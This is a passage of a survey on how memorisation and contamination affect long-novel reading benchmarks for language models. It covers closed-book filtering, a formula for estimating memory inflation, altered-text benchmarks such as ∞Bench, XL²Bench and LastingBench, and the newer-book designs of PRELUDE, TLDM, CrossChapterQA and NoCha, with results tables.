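A closed-book filter changes what a benchmark measures, because the questions that models can answer from memory are not a random sample. Most writing about a novel concerns the main plot, so questions about the plot are the most likely to be removed. "Who is Pip's benefactor?" would probably be removed, while a question about what Pip ate on a particular evening might remain. Yet a good reader of *Great Expectations* should understand how the convict's secret shapes the whole story. A test without such questions may measure the ability to find details more than the ability to follow a novel. Du and colleagues show that the remaining questions cover many categories, such as characters, events and reasons, but they don't compare them with the discarded ones.

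A filter also treats lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose that four models each have a 5 per cent chance of guessing the answer to a question about a novel they have never seen. If their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19

The filter would therefore discard 19 per cent of good questions. On a multiple-choice test with four options, where each model has a 25 per cent chance of guessing correctly, it would discard 68 per cent. SagaScale's short free-form answers are much harder to guess, but a model could still guess some of them, particularly small numbers.

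*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) used a less drastic rule, dropping a question only if at least two of three models answered it correctly. If each model guessed independently with a 25 per cent chance of being right, this would remove about 16 per cent of questions instead of 68. But it also keeps any question that only one of the models has memorised.

Their benchmark also shows that models can guess some answers. It consists of newly invented criminal, medical and financial case files, which no model could have memorised, but the rule still removed 190 of its 1,604 questions. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of long documents, reports that 12 models averaged 31 per cent accuracy without the document and 73 per cent with it. Without the document, models could often still answer questions that drew on common sense or general policy, but not those about specific details. Questions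 about novels can be guessed in a similar way, since a reader who knows the conventions of Victorian fiction can often predict who will inherit the money.

SagaScale also scored the four models it had used as filters, which gives the other models a small advantage. For example, the filter removed questions that only GPT-4.1 remembered but kept those that only o1 remembered. Moharir and colleagues describe the later closed-book scores of their own filter models as a "downward-biased floor by construction". The bias seems modest in SagaScale, because models outside the filter did about as badly without the novels as the filter models did, and two of the filter models were among the top three with the full text. o1's score could serve as a fairer check than Gemini's, but o1 comes from the same company as GPT-4.1 and may have learned from much the same data.

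The filter also depends on the models of 2025. Larger models generally memorise famous texts better, as Nikolić found, and a newer one may correctly answer closed-book questions that all four missed. Du and colleagues have published SagaScale's questions and answers, so later models could also learn them directly. NovelQA's answers are private, which reduces this risk. Researchers could repeat the closed-book test with each new model and drop the questions it answers correctly, but the benchmark would keep shrinking, and scores from different years would no longer be comparable. It is simpler to keep the questions and report every model's closed-book score beside its score with the text.

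### Estimating how much memory adds

The two scores give a rough estimate of how much memory has raised a result. Suppose that a model answers a share *r* of the questions from memory, always correctly, and reads the text to answer the rest, with accuracy *u*. Its score with the text, *A*, is then:

*A* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*u*

Rearranging this gives the model's reading accuracy:

*u* = (*A* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

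For example, a model that scores 80 per cent with the text and answers 40 per cent of the questions from memory has *A* = 0.80 and *r* = 0.40. Its reading accuracy is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, so memory has inflated its score by about 13 points. The model could have found many of the remembered answers in the text as well, so subtracting 40 from 80 would underestimate its reading accuracy at 40 per cent.

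The inflation equals *r*(1 − *u*), so memory adds most to a score when recall is high and reading ability is low, and adds nothing when reading is perfect. The table applies the formula to some of the results above, using the closed-book score as *r*. The NovelQA scores are for free-form answers.

| Model and benchmark | Without the text | With the text | Estimated reading accuracy | Estimated inflation |
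|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SagaScale | 10.4% | 79.6% | 77% | 2 points |
| Claude 2.1, NovelQA | 22.4% | 46.0% | 30% | 16 points |
| InternLM2-Chat-7B, NovelQA | 14.1% | 30.9% | 20% | 11 points |
| GPT-4, NovelQA | 34.3% | 46.9% | 19% | 28 points |

The low figure for Gemini shows what the filter achieved. But the formula also implies that GPT-4 read no better than InternLM2-Chat-7B, a far smaller model, which is hard to believe. The formula gives a similarly odd result when applied to Bohnet and colleagues' data. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 87.7 per cent on *Les Misérables* without the text and 92.2 with it, so its estimated reading accuracy is 37 per cent. The same calculation gives 86 per cent for *The Wild Huntress*, but it is very unlikely that Gemini read one novel more than twice as well as the other.

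The most likely explanation is that questions differ in difficulty. The answers a model remembers tend to concern prominent events, which are also easy to find in the text. The remaining questions include some about obscure details and some with faulty reference answers, so accuracy on them does not reliably indicate accuracy on the whole set. In the example with *A* = 0.80, suppose the model could have answered 90 per cent of the remembered questions by reading. Its score from reading alone would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.76, so memory would have added 4 points rather than 13.

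Guessing also makes the formula overstate the effect of memory. If the 40 per cent closed-book score came from a four-option multiple-choice test, random guessing would account for part of it. The correction used for QuALITY reduces the remembered share to 20 per cent, which gives a reading accuracy of 75 per cent and an inflation of 5 points. Clues in the answer options could reduce the remembered share further.

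The formula understates the effect of memory, because memory can also help a model to read. A model that has forgotten how many candles Madame Magloire lit may still remember who she is and roughly when the bishop's dinner takes place, and so find the passage more easily. The closed-book test counts the answer as unknown, so the formula credits a correct open-book answer entirely to reading. If the model in the example would answer only 55 per cent of questions correctly on an equally difficult but unfamiliar novel, its score would be inflated by 25 points. The text may also prompt the model to recall things that the question alone did not, as longer prompts did for *Beloved*.

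Comparing the answers question by question avoids one of the formula's assumptions. A model may answer a question correctly from memory, then get it wrong when given 200,000 tokens to work through. Researchers who keep both sets of answers can measure how often this happens, and how often the model corrects a wrong closed-book answer when given the text. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) proposes testing the same questions under four conditions: with no evidence, with the whole text, with retrieved passages, and with only the relevant evidence. The last condition would help separate questions that are hard to answer from those whose evidence is hard to find. Only a test on a book new to the model can show how well it reads a novel it has never encountered.

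The formula also implies that answering from memory reduces the measured difference between methods tested with the same model. Suppose a model reads with 70 per cent accuracy using one retrieval method and 60 per cent using another. If it answers 40 per cent of the questions from memory in both cases, the scores are 82 and 76, so a ten-point difference shrinks to six. Researchers still use NovelQA for such comparisons. *Storyline Trees* (Ou and Lapata, 2026), for example, uses it to test a system that organises a novel by its plotlines and lets a model choose which scenes to look at next.

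Singh and Weems compared a method that first selects promising chapters with one that searches the whole book at once. On NovelQA's multiple-choice questions, a Claude model scored 55.7 per cent with chapter selection and 56.8 per cent with whole-book search, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both methods supplied only a tiny part of each novel, and Singh and Weems acknowledge that the model "carries most of the load". GPT-4 had scored 60.9 per cent on the full set of questions without any text. That score comes from a different model and somewhat different questions, but without a closed-book score for the Claude model, we cannot tell how much either method helped.

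## Altered texts and new tasks: ∞Bench, XL²Bench, PRELUDE and CrossChapterQA

Closed-book filtering removes the questions that models can answer from memory, which are often about the plot. Some benchmark builders have tried to keep both the famous novels and the questions about them, either by altering the text so that a remembered answer is no longer correct or by setting a task that no study guide covers.

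### New names for old characters

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) released *∞Bench*, a set of 12 tests with very long inputs, four of them based on novels. They expected models' training data to include the novels, along with film versions and online discussion. Their annotators therefore made "fake novels" by replacing the most prominent names, mainly those of the leading characters, with unrelated ones. They made the same changes in the questions, answers and reference summaries. Some novels kept their original names because they were brand-new or too little known for models to identify.

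The English questions are about novels averaging roughly 190,000 tokens. Answering them requires collecting or sifting information, for example by adding up what a character spent on lunches. On the 229 multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 scored 67 per cent and Kimi-Chat, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 72 per cent. Zhang and colleagues did not report scores for the unaltered novels, so these results cannot show whether the new names made any difference.

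A later experiment suggests that models can do well on these questions without the text. In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o about 100 of them without the novels. It scored 77 per cent, compared with 25 for guessing, and 85 per cent when given 20 relevant passages. Some of the 77 per cent probably came from clues in the answer options, as on QuALITY, and some from novels in which the names had not been changed. But if the text adds only eight points, the test is a poor measure of how well a model reads.

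Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, compared original and renamed texts using six tests about fictional characters, mostly from television and film. They replaced the names with placeholders such as "P0", new names from the same culture, or names from a different culture (Sheldon and Amy became Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang). Names from a different culture were the most effective at stopping models from identifying a passage's source. The table shows accuracy before and after renaming on three of the tests.

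| Test | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking in a television scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Questions about scenes from *Friends* | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| A character's personality, from a passage in a novel | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

People's accuracy on the original and renamed items differed by at most 2.2 points, so the new names had not made the items much harder to understand. The models' largest losses came on the speaker test, where the answer is a name. The novel test is closer to the benchmarks in the earlier sections, and two of the three models lost only four points on it. A small loss is hard to interpret because memory may have contributed little to the original score, or the model may have recognised the story despite the new names and kept using what it remembered.

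### When a remembered answer becomes wrong

Changing a detail of a story has a different effect from changing a name. In Charles Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, for example, the ghost of Jacob Marley visits his former business partner, Ebenezer Scrooge, seven years to the night after Marley's death. A benchmark builder could change either a name or a detail in this story and ask the same question.

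| Version | Question | Correct answer | Remembered answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | How long has Marley been dead when his ghost visits Scrooge? | Seven years | Seven years |
| Names changed | How long has Haldane been dead when his ghost visits Pruett? | Seven years | Seven years |
| Detail changed | How long has Marley been dead when his ghost visits Scrooge? | Nine years | Seven years |

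Even with the names changed, a model can identify this story from the miser, the underpaid clerk with a sick son and the three spirits on Christmas Eve, and can then answer "seven years" without finding the passage. In the third version, that answer is wrong. It also suggests that the model relied on memory, since a model that had merely misread the text would have little reason to choose seven.

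Testing a model on both the original and the changed details allows a rough estimate of how much it relies on memory. The formula from the closed-book comparison, *A* = *r* + (1 − *r*)*u*, still gives its score on the original text, if *r* is now the share of questions on which it follows its memory even with the text in front of it, and *u* is its accuracy in reading for the rest. If the editors change the answer to every question, the remembered answers all become wrong, and its score on the altered text is:

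*B* = (1 − *r*)*u*

Subtracting one from the other gives *r* = *A* − *B*, and then *u* = *B* / (1 − *r*). A model that scores 76 per cent on the original text and 56 per cent on the altered text answers 20 per cent of the questions from memory and reads with 70 per cent accuracy on the rest. The original score overstates its reading accuracy by six points, and the altered score understates it by 14. A low score on an altered benchmark alone can therefore reflect reliance on memory rather than poor reading. The calculation also assumes that the edits make the text no harder to follow.

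Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LastingBench*, automated this kind of change for general question-answering tests, not novels. Their program works in four steps:

1. It looks for signs of memory, for example by asking a question without its text.
2. A reasoning model answers the question with the text, and a search program uses its reasoning to find the passages that support the answer.
3. A model writes several versions of those passages that contradict the original facts, such as by moving something from Dubai to Mars.
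4. The program keeps the version that conflicts most with what the model already believes.

Most models scored lower on the altered tests. The largest fall on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, was 30 per cent, for DeepSeek V3. Scores fell less when the researchers replaced the answer with a random alternative instead. But the most contradictory version may also be the least believable, so a model that fails to answer that something happened on Mars is not necessarily reciting its training data.

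In another test, Fang and colleagues left the texts unchanged and reversed the meaning of the questions. Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40 per cent of the reversed HotpotQA questions, compared with 18 per cent for GPT-4o. Counting these answers is more direct than comparing total scores, because it separates errors that match what the model has probably memorised from other mistakes.

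Altering a text works best for small facts. An editor can change the date of Marley's death in a few sentences, but replacing Dr Sheppard as Roger Ackroyd's murderer would require rewriting clues throughout the novel. A benchmark of altered details may therefore test too little of the main plot, as a filtered benchmark does.

### Translation, replacement and a second story

Ni, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *XL²Bench*, tried three alterations on Chinese and English novels, using language models for much of the work:

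- *Translation:* a model translated the Chinese novels into English and the English ones into Chinese, along with the questions and answers.
- *Replacement:* a model extracted names, places, times and other key details from each chapter and wrote substitutes, which the researchers then used throughout the novel and the tasks.
- *Insertion:* the researchers added an unrelated short story as an extra chapter, with a sentence to announce the interruption and another to end it. They merged the short story's tasks with those for the novel.

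Translating a book changes its wording but not its plot. Someone who has read *Les Misérables* in French can answer questions about it in English, and a language model often can too. Replacing a date or place can go further, because it may make a remembered answer wrong. Inserting text gives the model something new to read, but doesn't change the answers to questions about the original novel.

The researchers compared the altered novels with the originals and discussed the results for one model, InternLM2-Chat-20B. The table shows some of its scores, out of 100. Scores for the first two tasks measure accuracy, and the others measure shared wording.

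| Task | Original | Translated | Details replaced | Story inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chapters | 53.3 | 52.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Say which chapter a passage is from | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
| Answer questions | 9.8 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 3.4 |
| Summarise the novel | 17.3 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 13.4 |
| Describe a character | 22.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Speak as a character | 11.7 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 13.8 |

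Ni and colleagues concluded that the alterations reduce the effect of contamination to some extent. The results partly support this, since scores fell sharply for describing characters, where remembering the plot helps, but hardly changed for counting chapters, where it does not.

But the last column suggests that the scores may have fallen for another reason. The inserted story left every character in the novel unchanged, so a memory of them should have stayed useful, yet the score for describing them fell from 22.0 to 2.5. Something else must have made the task harder or the scoring harsher. The model may have confused the two stories, or the merged tasks may have required answers that it had no reason to give. If insertion can lower scores this much without removing any useful memory, the similar falls after translation and replacement are weak evidence that those methods removed it.

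Researchers could help settle this by making the same edits to a control novel that the model has never encountered. If the score fell by 15 points on a famous novel and by 10 on the control, memory would explain only about five points of the famous novel's drop.

### How editing damages a story

An edited novel can contradict itself. Dickens mentions the seven years since Marley's death several times. Scrooge tells two charity collectors that Marley died "seven years ago", and the ghost later says that Scrooge's chain was as heavy as his own "seven Christmas Eves ago". If an editor changes only the first of these to nine, the text supports two answers. A careful reader might then choose seven and be marked wrong, as would a model that answered from memory.

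Names cause similar trouble. The horse in Anna Sewell's *Black Beauty* is also called Darkie, Black Auster, Jack, Blackie and Old Crony as he passes from owner to owner. A program that replaces only "Black Beauty" leaves the other names, which identify the book and may seem to belong to different horses. Replacing details chapter by chapter, as in XL²Bench, could also give one town two new names, or change the date of a wedding but not of the birth that follows it.

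Another benchmark creates errors like these on purpose. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) describes Flawed Fictions, in which language models put plot holes and continuity errors into short stories from Project Gutenberg and people filter the results. A model then has to say whether a story contains a plot hole. Qwen2.5-32B was right about 53 per cent of the time and o3-mini 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. A benchmark builder who had asked either of these models to check an altered novel would probably have missed many contradictions. Newer models may well be better at it, but people who know the book are still the safest check. (Memory could also help with Flawed Fictions itself, because a model that remembers the original story might notice what has changed.)

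### PRELUDE's invented prequels

Yu and colleagues left the novels unaltered and invented a new task. In PRELUDE, a model reads a short prequel, an account of something that supposedly happened to a character before the novel begins, and decides whether it is consistent with the book. The benchmark has 795 prequels, written about 40 characters in 13 books. Four of the books are in the public domain, including *The Count of Monte Cristo* and Jules Verne's *In Search of the Castaways*.

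Two of the prequels concern Abbé Faria, the learned prisoner who educates the hero of *The Count of Monte Cristo*:

- At 12, Faria entered the University of Bologna and astonished scholars by deciphering an alchemist's manuscript. The novel never mentions this, but it suits such a learned man, so the correct label is "consistent".
- Faria joined the Jesuits, went to Goa and secretly studied an ancient Indian medical text, which made him an expert on poisons. The annotators labelled this "contradict" because he never shows such expertise in the novel and does not speak Hindi.

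Study guides are unlikely to discuss either claim, and a reader has to consider what Faria does and knows throughout the book. Yu and colleagues found that 88 per cent of the prequels required evidence from more than one part of the story. The labels also involve some judgement. For instance, the medical text in the second example is in Sanskrit, so Faria's ignorance of Hindi is hardly decisive.

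GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the prequels from a prompt that named the book and the character but included none of the text, so the method depends on models that can already recall the novels. It would be hard to use with a forgotten book, because a model that had never encountered it would have no information about the character whose past it had to invent. Four annotators, who had each read their assigned books several times, then labelled the prequels, spending about ten minutes on each.

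PRELUDE tested people and models on a sample of 100 prequels. It also checked whether the reasons they gave for correct labels were valid, using the best of several runs for the models.

| System | Source supplied | Correct label | Correct label and valid reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 69% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 65% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 40 passages from the book | 66% | 47% |
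| OpenAI Deep Research | the web | 63% | 51% |
| People familiar with the book | the book | 82% | 79% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent. The result for Deep Research, which searches the web, supports the claim that existing commentary does not contain the answers. The last column matters as much as the scores because, with only two possible labels, a model can easily choose the correct one through faulty reasoning.

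The prequels were new, so no model could have memorised the labels, but a model could still use its memory of the novel. On the full set, Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved the best result without any text, scoring 65.1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels). It scored only 60.7 when given 40 retrieved passages, while GPT-4o improved from 57.8 to 62.9 with them. Yu and colleagues suggest that stronger models may rely on internal knowledge and neglect the text they receive. A simpler explanation is that the passages, which came to about 20,000 tokens or roughly a twentieth of an average book in the set, drew attention to minor inconsistencies. None of the reported tests gave a model the whole novel, so the results are weak evidence of how well a model would do after reading it.

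Without the text, six of the eight models scored 1.8 to 4.9 points higher on the public-domain books than on the full set, while the two Gemini models scored slightly lower. Such small gaps between different sets of books are poor evidence that the models memorised the public-domain books more.

Yu and colleagues also measured how much room each of several benchmarks leaves for improvement beyond memory. They took the difference between human accuracy *H* and a model's score without the book *M*, and divided it by the difference between human accuracy and guessing *G*:

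room beyond memory = (*H* − *M*) / (*H* − *G*)

The table gives GPT-4o's results on about 100 questions from each benchmark. DetectiveQA is a set of questions about detective novels. The human score for ∞Bench is an assumption based on its builders' claim that people can answer almost every question.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Without the book | With 20 passages | People | Room beyond memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
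| ∞Bench, multiple choice | 25.0 | 77.0 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 31% |
| NarrativeQA | 7.1 | 36.1 | 35.9 | 64.3 | 49% |
| DetectiveQA | 25.0 | 50.5 | 73.3 | 94.0 | 63% |
| PRELUDE | 50.0 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 82.0 | 81% |

PRELUDE does best by this measure, but the passages raised GPT-4o's score on it by only three points, compared with about 23 on DetectiveQA. A test can leave plenty of room to improve on a model's score from memory simply because the model does badly with or without the book. The NarrativeQA result is the most worrying, because GPT-4o did no better with 20 passages chosen using the correct answer than with no text.

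### The state of a story at a given point

A plot summary gives a story's outcome, but seldom where each character is at the end of a particular chapter. In *Too Long, Didn't Model*, Hamilton, Hicke and colleagues (2025) used such details in a benchmark called TLDM. They sampled at random from more than 6,000 works of fiction on Project Gutenberg and kept 40 novels with clear chapters and a single narrative, ten in each of four length bands. Random sampling should produce many more obscure books than a list of classics would.

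For each novel, a model has to summarise the story in one sentence per chapter, give every character's last known location, and estimate how much time has passed in the story. It does this for the first 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent of the chapters.

Nobody wrote reference answers, because that would have required people to read and annotate all 40 novels. The researchers instead had each model process the chapters separately, combined the results, and compared them with the same model's answers from the full text. A score of 1 means complete agreement. The score measures consistency, so a model that makes the same mistake both times is not penalised.

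On complete novels, GPT-4.1's summaries scored between 0.80 and 0.82 in every length band, compared with 0.27 for randomly paired texts. Its scores for characters' locations never exceeded 0.27 and fell to 0.09 for novels above 128,000 tokens. Several other models became much less consistent on longer books. For example, Gemma 3 27B's summary scores fell from 0.72 on the shortest novels to 0.16 on those between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens.

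Hamilton and colleagues also gave the models only the title and author. Average scores fell by about a third for summaries and to almost zero for locations, but did not fall for elapsed time. They saw limited evidence of memorisation. The summary scores could partly reflect remembered plots, although models can also make some plausible guesses from a title and the conventions of an author's period. The elapsed-time result suggests that a general sense of how much time novels cover works as well as reading the text, which makes that task a poor test of either memory or comprehension.

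Characters' locations seem hardest to supply from memory, but the models also did badly on them when given the text. The title-only test also cannot show how much memory helps when the text is present, a limitation that *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) notes for closed-book tests in general. All of TLDM's prompts, even those for single chapters, included the title and author, so a model that recalled the plot could have used it in both sets of answers, which would make them agree more closely.

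### CrossChapterQA and a separate score for evidence

A benchmark can also check where an answer came from. In *Reading Between the Chapters*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) introduced CrossChapterQA, which has 1,853 questions about 14 classics, including *Black Beauty*, *Persuasion* and *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. They acknowledge that the books are almost certainly in the models' training data, so some answers may come from memory. They therefore list the chapters needed to answer each question.

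Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the questions as it worked through each book, along with an answer and evidence from every required chapter. GPT-5.7 Sol wrote a second answer without seeing the first, and GPT-6 Astra graded both without knowing which model had written each. Most questions require two or three chapters, and the first and last of these are typically about half a book apart. The questions never name a chapter, because that would show a system where to look.

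One question about *Black Beauty* asks which cough the reader hears three times and what it comes to mean. Ginger, a mare, coughs during a stable fire in chapter 16, after hard hunting in chapter 24 and on a London cab stand in chapter 40, by which time the cough is a sign of her ruined health.

Sumit and colleagues used the questions to develop LadderRAG, a retrieval system that indexes a book as passages, chapter summaries and five overview cards, on subjects such as characters and chronology. They scored its retrieval separately from its answers, using what they call location recall:

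location recall = required chapters among the retrieved passages / all required chapters

For the question about the cough, the first version of LadderRAG found none of the three chapters (location recall 0/3) and attributed the cough to Jerry, a cab driver. The final version found all three (3/3) and correctly named Ginger.

The first version of the system answered 1,119 of the questions. A model judge found that 191 answers contradicted the reference or concerned the wrong events or characters. Of these, 178 were answers to questions about the 13 books that the team had not used to develop the system. On those 178 questions, average location recall rose from 0.36 with the first version to 0.79 with the last, and the number of questions for which the system found none of the required chapters fell from 58 to 6.

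The team chose these questions because the first version had failed on them, and the worst results tend to improve on a second attempt. This probably explains only a small part of the rise, because the first version's recall averaged 0.46 even on the questions that the judge had not flagged. Location recall also depends on the length of the book. A system that retrieves passages from three randomly chosen sections will on average find 60 per cent of the required sections in *A Christmas Carol*, which has five, but 6 per cent in *Black Beauty*, which has 49. A system that returned every chapter would score 1, so location recall means little unless researchers also report how much text the system retrieved.

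Location recall is harder to inflate from memory than answer accuracy. A model that remembers Ginger's decline can name her regardless of which passages it receives, and it gets full credit for the answer. Its location recall stays at zero until the search finds the relevant chapters. A correct answer with low recall is therefore a reason to suspect memory, although it isn't proof. LadderRAG's summaries and cards can also supply an answer without any of the required passages, and the judge did not count partial answers or refusals as failures.

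Good evidence does not guarantee a good answer either. The table shows how five versions of the system performed on 80 questions about *Black Beauty*, the book the team used for development.

| Version | Location recall | Answers the judge flagged as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 2 | 0.52 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.72 | 30% |
| 4b (final) | 0.71 | 21% |

Version 3 found more of the required chapters than version 2 but gave worse answers, because a new checking step often rejected correct passages that did not use the question's words. Version 4 dropped the summaries and most of the cards, and did poorly on questions about why a book is arranged as it is. The final version restored the summaries and cards. Human raters gave its answers to the 191 questions an average of 6.88 out of 10 when it had found every required chapter and 5.99 when it had not.

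Memorised text can still affect the evidence score through a system's search terms. In version 4, a planning model split each question into parts and proposed search terms. Sumit and colleagues noticed that it was steering searches towards scenes it had guessed, so they added a rule that discarded any proposed term containing a word that wasn't in the question. Without such a rule, a planner that had memorised *Black Beauty* could turn the question about the cough into a search for "Ginger" and "stable fire". That search would find chapter 16 and raise location recall because of what the planner had learned in training.

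The researchers did not establish whether the guesses came from memory, and a wrong guess would lower the score. An earlier planner that picked chapters from an outline of the book reduced recall from 0.52 to 0.49. The planner could still use memory under the new rule, because it turns descriptions into characters' names with the help of one of the cards. Running the same planner on a renamed copy of the novel, or comparing it with a search that uses only the question's words, would help to show how much it depends on memory of the novel.

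The team plans to release the questions and answers under an open licence and warns that they may leak into training data. If the lists of required chapters leak too, a later model could learn which chapters to search as well as the answers.

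## NoCha: recent novels in place of old ones

Marzena Karpinska, Katherine Thai and three colleagues describe NoCha (short for "A Novel Challenge"), a benchmark released in 2024, in *One Thousand and One Pairs*. They used novels so new that models were unlikely to have trained on them, because changing the names in an old novel does not stop a model from recognising it. When they gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from ∞Bench's "fake" novels, the model recognised the originals and identified the changes.

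If a novel comes out after a developer has collected a model's training data, the model can't have learned the plot from the book, a study guide or a leaked answer file. Earlier tests by Srivastava and colleagues support this, as the models could hardly name any characters from books published in 2024. But a new novel may continue a series that the training data covers well, so the NoCha team asked for claims that nobody could judge without reading that particular book.

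### Finding people who had read the books

The NoCha team recruited 18 freelancers and five volunteers, asked which novels from 2023 and 2024 they had read, and bought those. This avoided paying people to read the books, which would have added roughly $10,000 to $20,000, because a typical novel takes at least eight to ten hours to read and the freelancers charged $18 to $30 an hour. NovelQA's builders saved money in the same way, but their students had mostly read classics. Some of NoCha's readers had received advance copies and could write about books that were not yet on sale.

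The benchmark covers four classics and 63 recent books, one of which is a collection of essays. The books average about 98,600 words. For each book, a reader wrote a true claim about the characters or events, then a false version of it that still contained some truth. The guidelines warned against simply swapping one name for another, because that would make the false claim too easy to spot. Readers also explained why each false claim was false.

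The readers wrote six to ten pairs an hour, but good pairs became much harder to think of after the first 10 to 15 for a book. The 1,001 pairs cost $3,330, including checks but not the time of two researchers, who each spent about 160 hours reviewing claims and corresponding with the readers. A language model supplied one of the two claims in about 30 per cent of the pairs.

### Why the claims come in pairs

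One pair concerns *The Tainted Cup*, a fantasy mystery by Robert Jackson Bennett. A character called Nusis examines a "reagents key" from a wooden chest. The key supposedly opens a portal but is really the cure for a poison, so she makes no progress.

- *True claim:* despite her skills, Nusis can't work out what type of portal the key opens.
- *False claim:* Nusis uses her skills to work out what type of portal the key opens.

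One model rejected the true claim on the mistaken ground that the key had not come from the chest. It also rejected the false claim, this time without disputing that detail. On an ordinary true-or-false test, the second answer would have earned a point. NoCha gives credit only if a model judges both claims correctly, so this model received none for the pair.

The rule also lowers the expected score for random guessing from 50 to 25 per cent, because a model must guess both labels in a pair correctly. A model that labels every claim false gets half of the claims right but none of the pairs.

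GPT-4o's results show how much difference this makes. The team reported how many true claims, false claims and complete pairs the model got right among the 617 pairs it attempted. Those counts are enough to work out how many pairs fall into each of the four combinations of right and wrong answers.

| | Called the false claim false | Called the false claim true |
|---|---|---|
| Called the true claim true | 344 | 134 |
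| Called the true claim false | 124 | 15 |

GPT-4o judged 77 per cent of the individual claims correctly, but it judged both claims correctly in only 344 pairs (55.8 per cent). In 258 pairs, it gave both claims the same label, although each pair contains one true claim and one false claim.

GPT-4o rarely got both labels in a pair wrong. Blind guessing would get both wrong as often as both right, so it probably explains only about 15 of the 344 correct pairs. Luck may have contributed more in pairs where GPT-4o guessed only one label.

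### What the models scored

To measure human performance, the team asked new readers of six of the books to label 152 claims, which made up 76 pairs. The readers gave the expected label to 148 claims, or 97.4 per cent. The four mistakes affected at most four pairs, so accuracy on pairs was at least 94.7 per cent.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model in 2024. Each model received the whole book with one claim at a time, except in the row for excerpts.

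| System | True claims | False claims | Both claims in a pair | Pairs attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 75.9 | 55.8 | 617 |
| GPT-4o, given 50 excerpts | 65.7 | 79.6 | 49.7 | 1,001 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2 | 64.7 | 49.4 | 937 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59.7 | 83.7 | 48.1 | 514 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3 | 83.5 | 41.0 | 937 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2 | 78.8 | 40.2 | 617 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 51.7 | 78.1 | 34.2 | 515 |
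| Command R, the best open model | 74.4 | 44.3 | 22.5 | 445 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | |

The models attempted different numbers of pairs because some books did not fit into their context windows and the Gemini models refused others. On the 354 pairs that all six commercial models completed, GPT-4o still led, with 58.2 per cent. None of the five open models beat guessing.

Four of the readers, each working on two of their own books, judged how much of the book someone would need to check the claims in 121 of the pairs. They judged that one or two sentences were enough for 12 per cent of the pairs, that 40 per cent needed a longer passage, and that 48 per cent needed evidence from across the book. The commercial models averaged 59.8 per cent on the sentence-level pairs and 41.6 per cent on the whole-book ones. The direction of this gap is plausible, but its size is uncertain because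 there were only 15 sentence-level pairs. GPT-4 Turbo had scored 100 per cent on a standard needle-in-a-haystack test, so even the sentence-level pairs were much harder than finding a planted sentence.

The models also did worse on speculative fiction (books with ghosts, magic or invented worlds). They averaged 38.8 per cent on these books, 46.8 per cent on contemporary realistic novels, set after the Second World War, and 56.4 per cent on historical ones, set before it. The team suggests that models can use their knowledge of the real world to follow a realistic story, whereas a fantasy world has different rules. If so, general knowledge from training can help with a new novel even when a model has no memory of the plot. The speculative books were also longer on average, but the historical novels were longer than the contemporary ones and the models still scored higher on them.

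A correct pair does not prove that a model understood the book. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for claims about seven books they knew. They found faulty explanations for 22 per cent of GPT-4o's correct labels and 66 per cent of Gemini 1.5 Flash's. For example, GPT-4o correctly rejected a claim about Laura McHugh's thriller *Safe and Sound* but supported its answer with a quotation that does not appear in the novel.

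Scores on NoCha rose within months, and *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4 per cent. That result dates from February 2025 or earlier, and the models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the gap between models and human readers may have closed since then.

### What the four classics show about memory

The four older books are *The Great Gatsby*, *Anne of Green Gables*, *Little Women* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. All were almost certainly in the models' training data. If memory helped a lot, the models should have scored higher on these than on the recent books.

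| Model | Classics | Books from 2023 | Books from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% (11 of 15) | 56.7% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.7% (10 of 15) | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50.0% (24 of 48) | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47.9% (23 of 48) | 45.7% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 31.2% (15 of 48) | 37.4% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.9% (11 of 48) | 41.9% | 42.0% |

Only the two GPT models did clearly better on the classics, and they were tested on just 15 classic pairs, all about *The Great Gatsby*, the only one of the four classics that fitted into their context windows. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse on the classics than on the new books. The results therefore show no consistent benefit from memory, but they can't rule one out, because the sets are small and nobody matched the claims for difficulty. A closed-book test would have helped, but the team did not report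 one.

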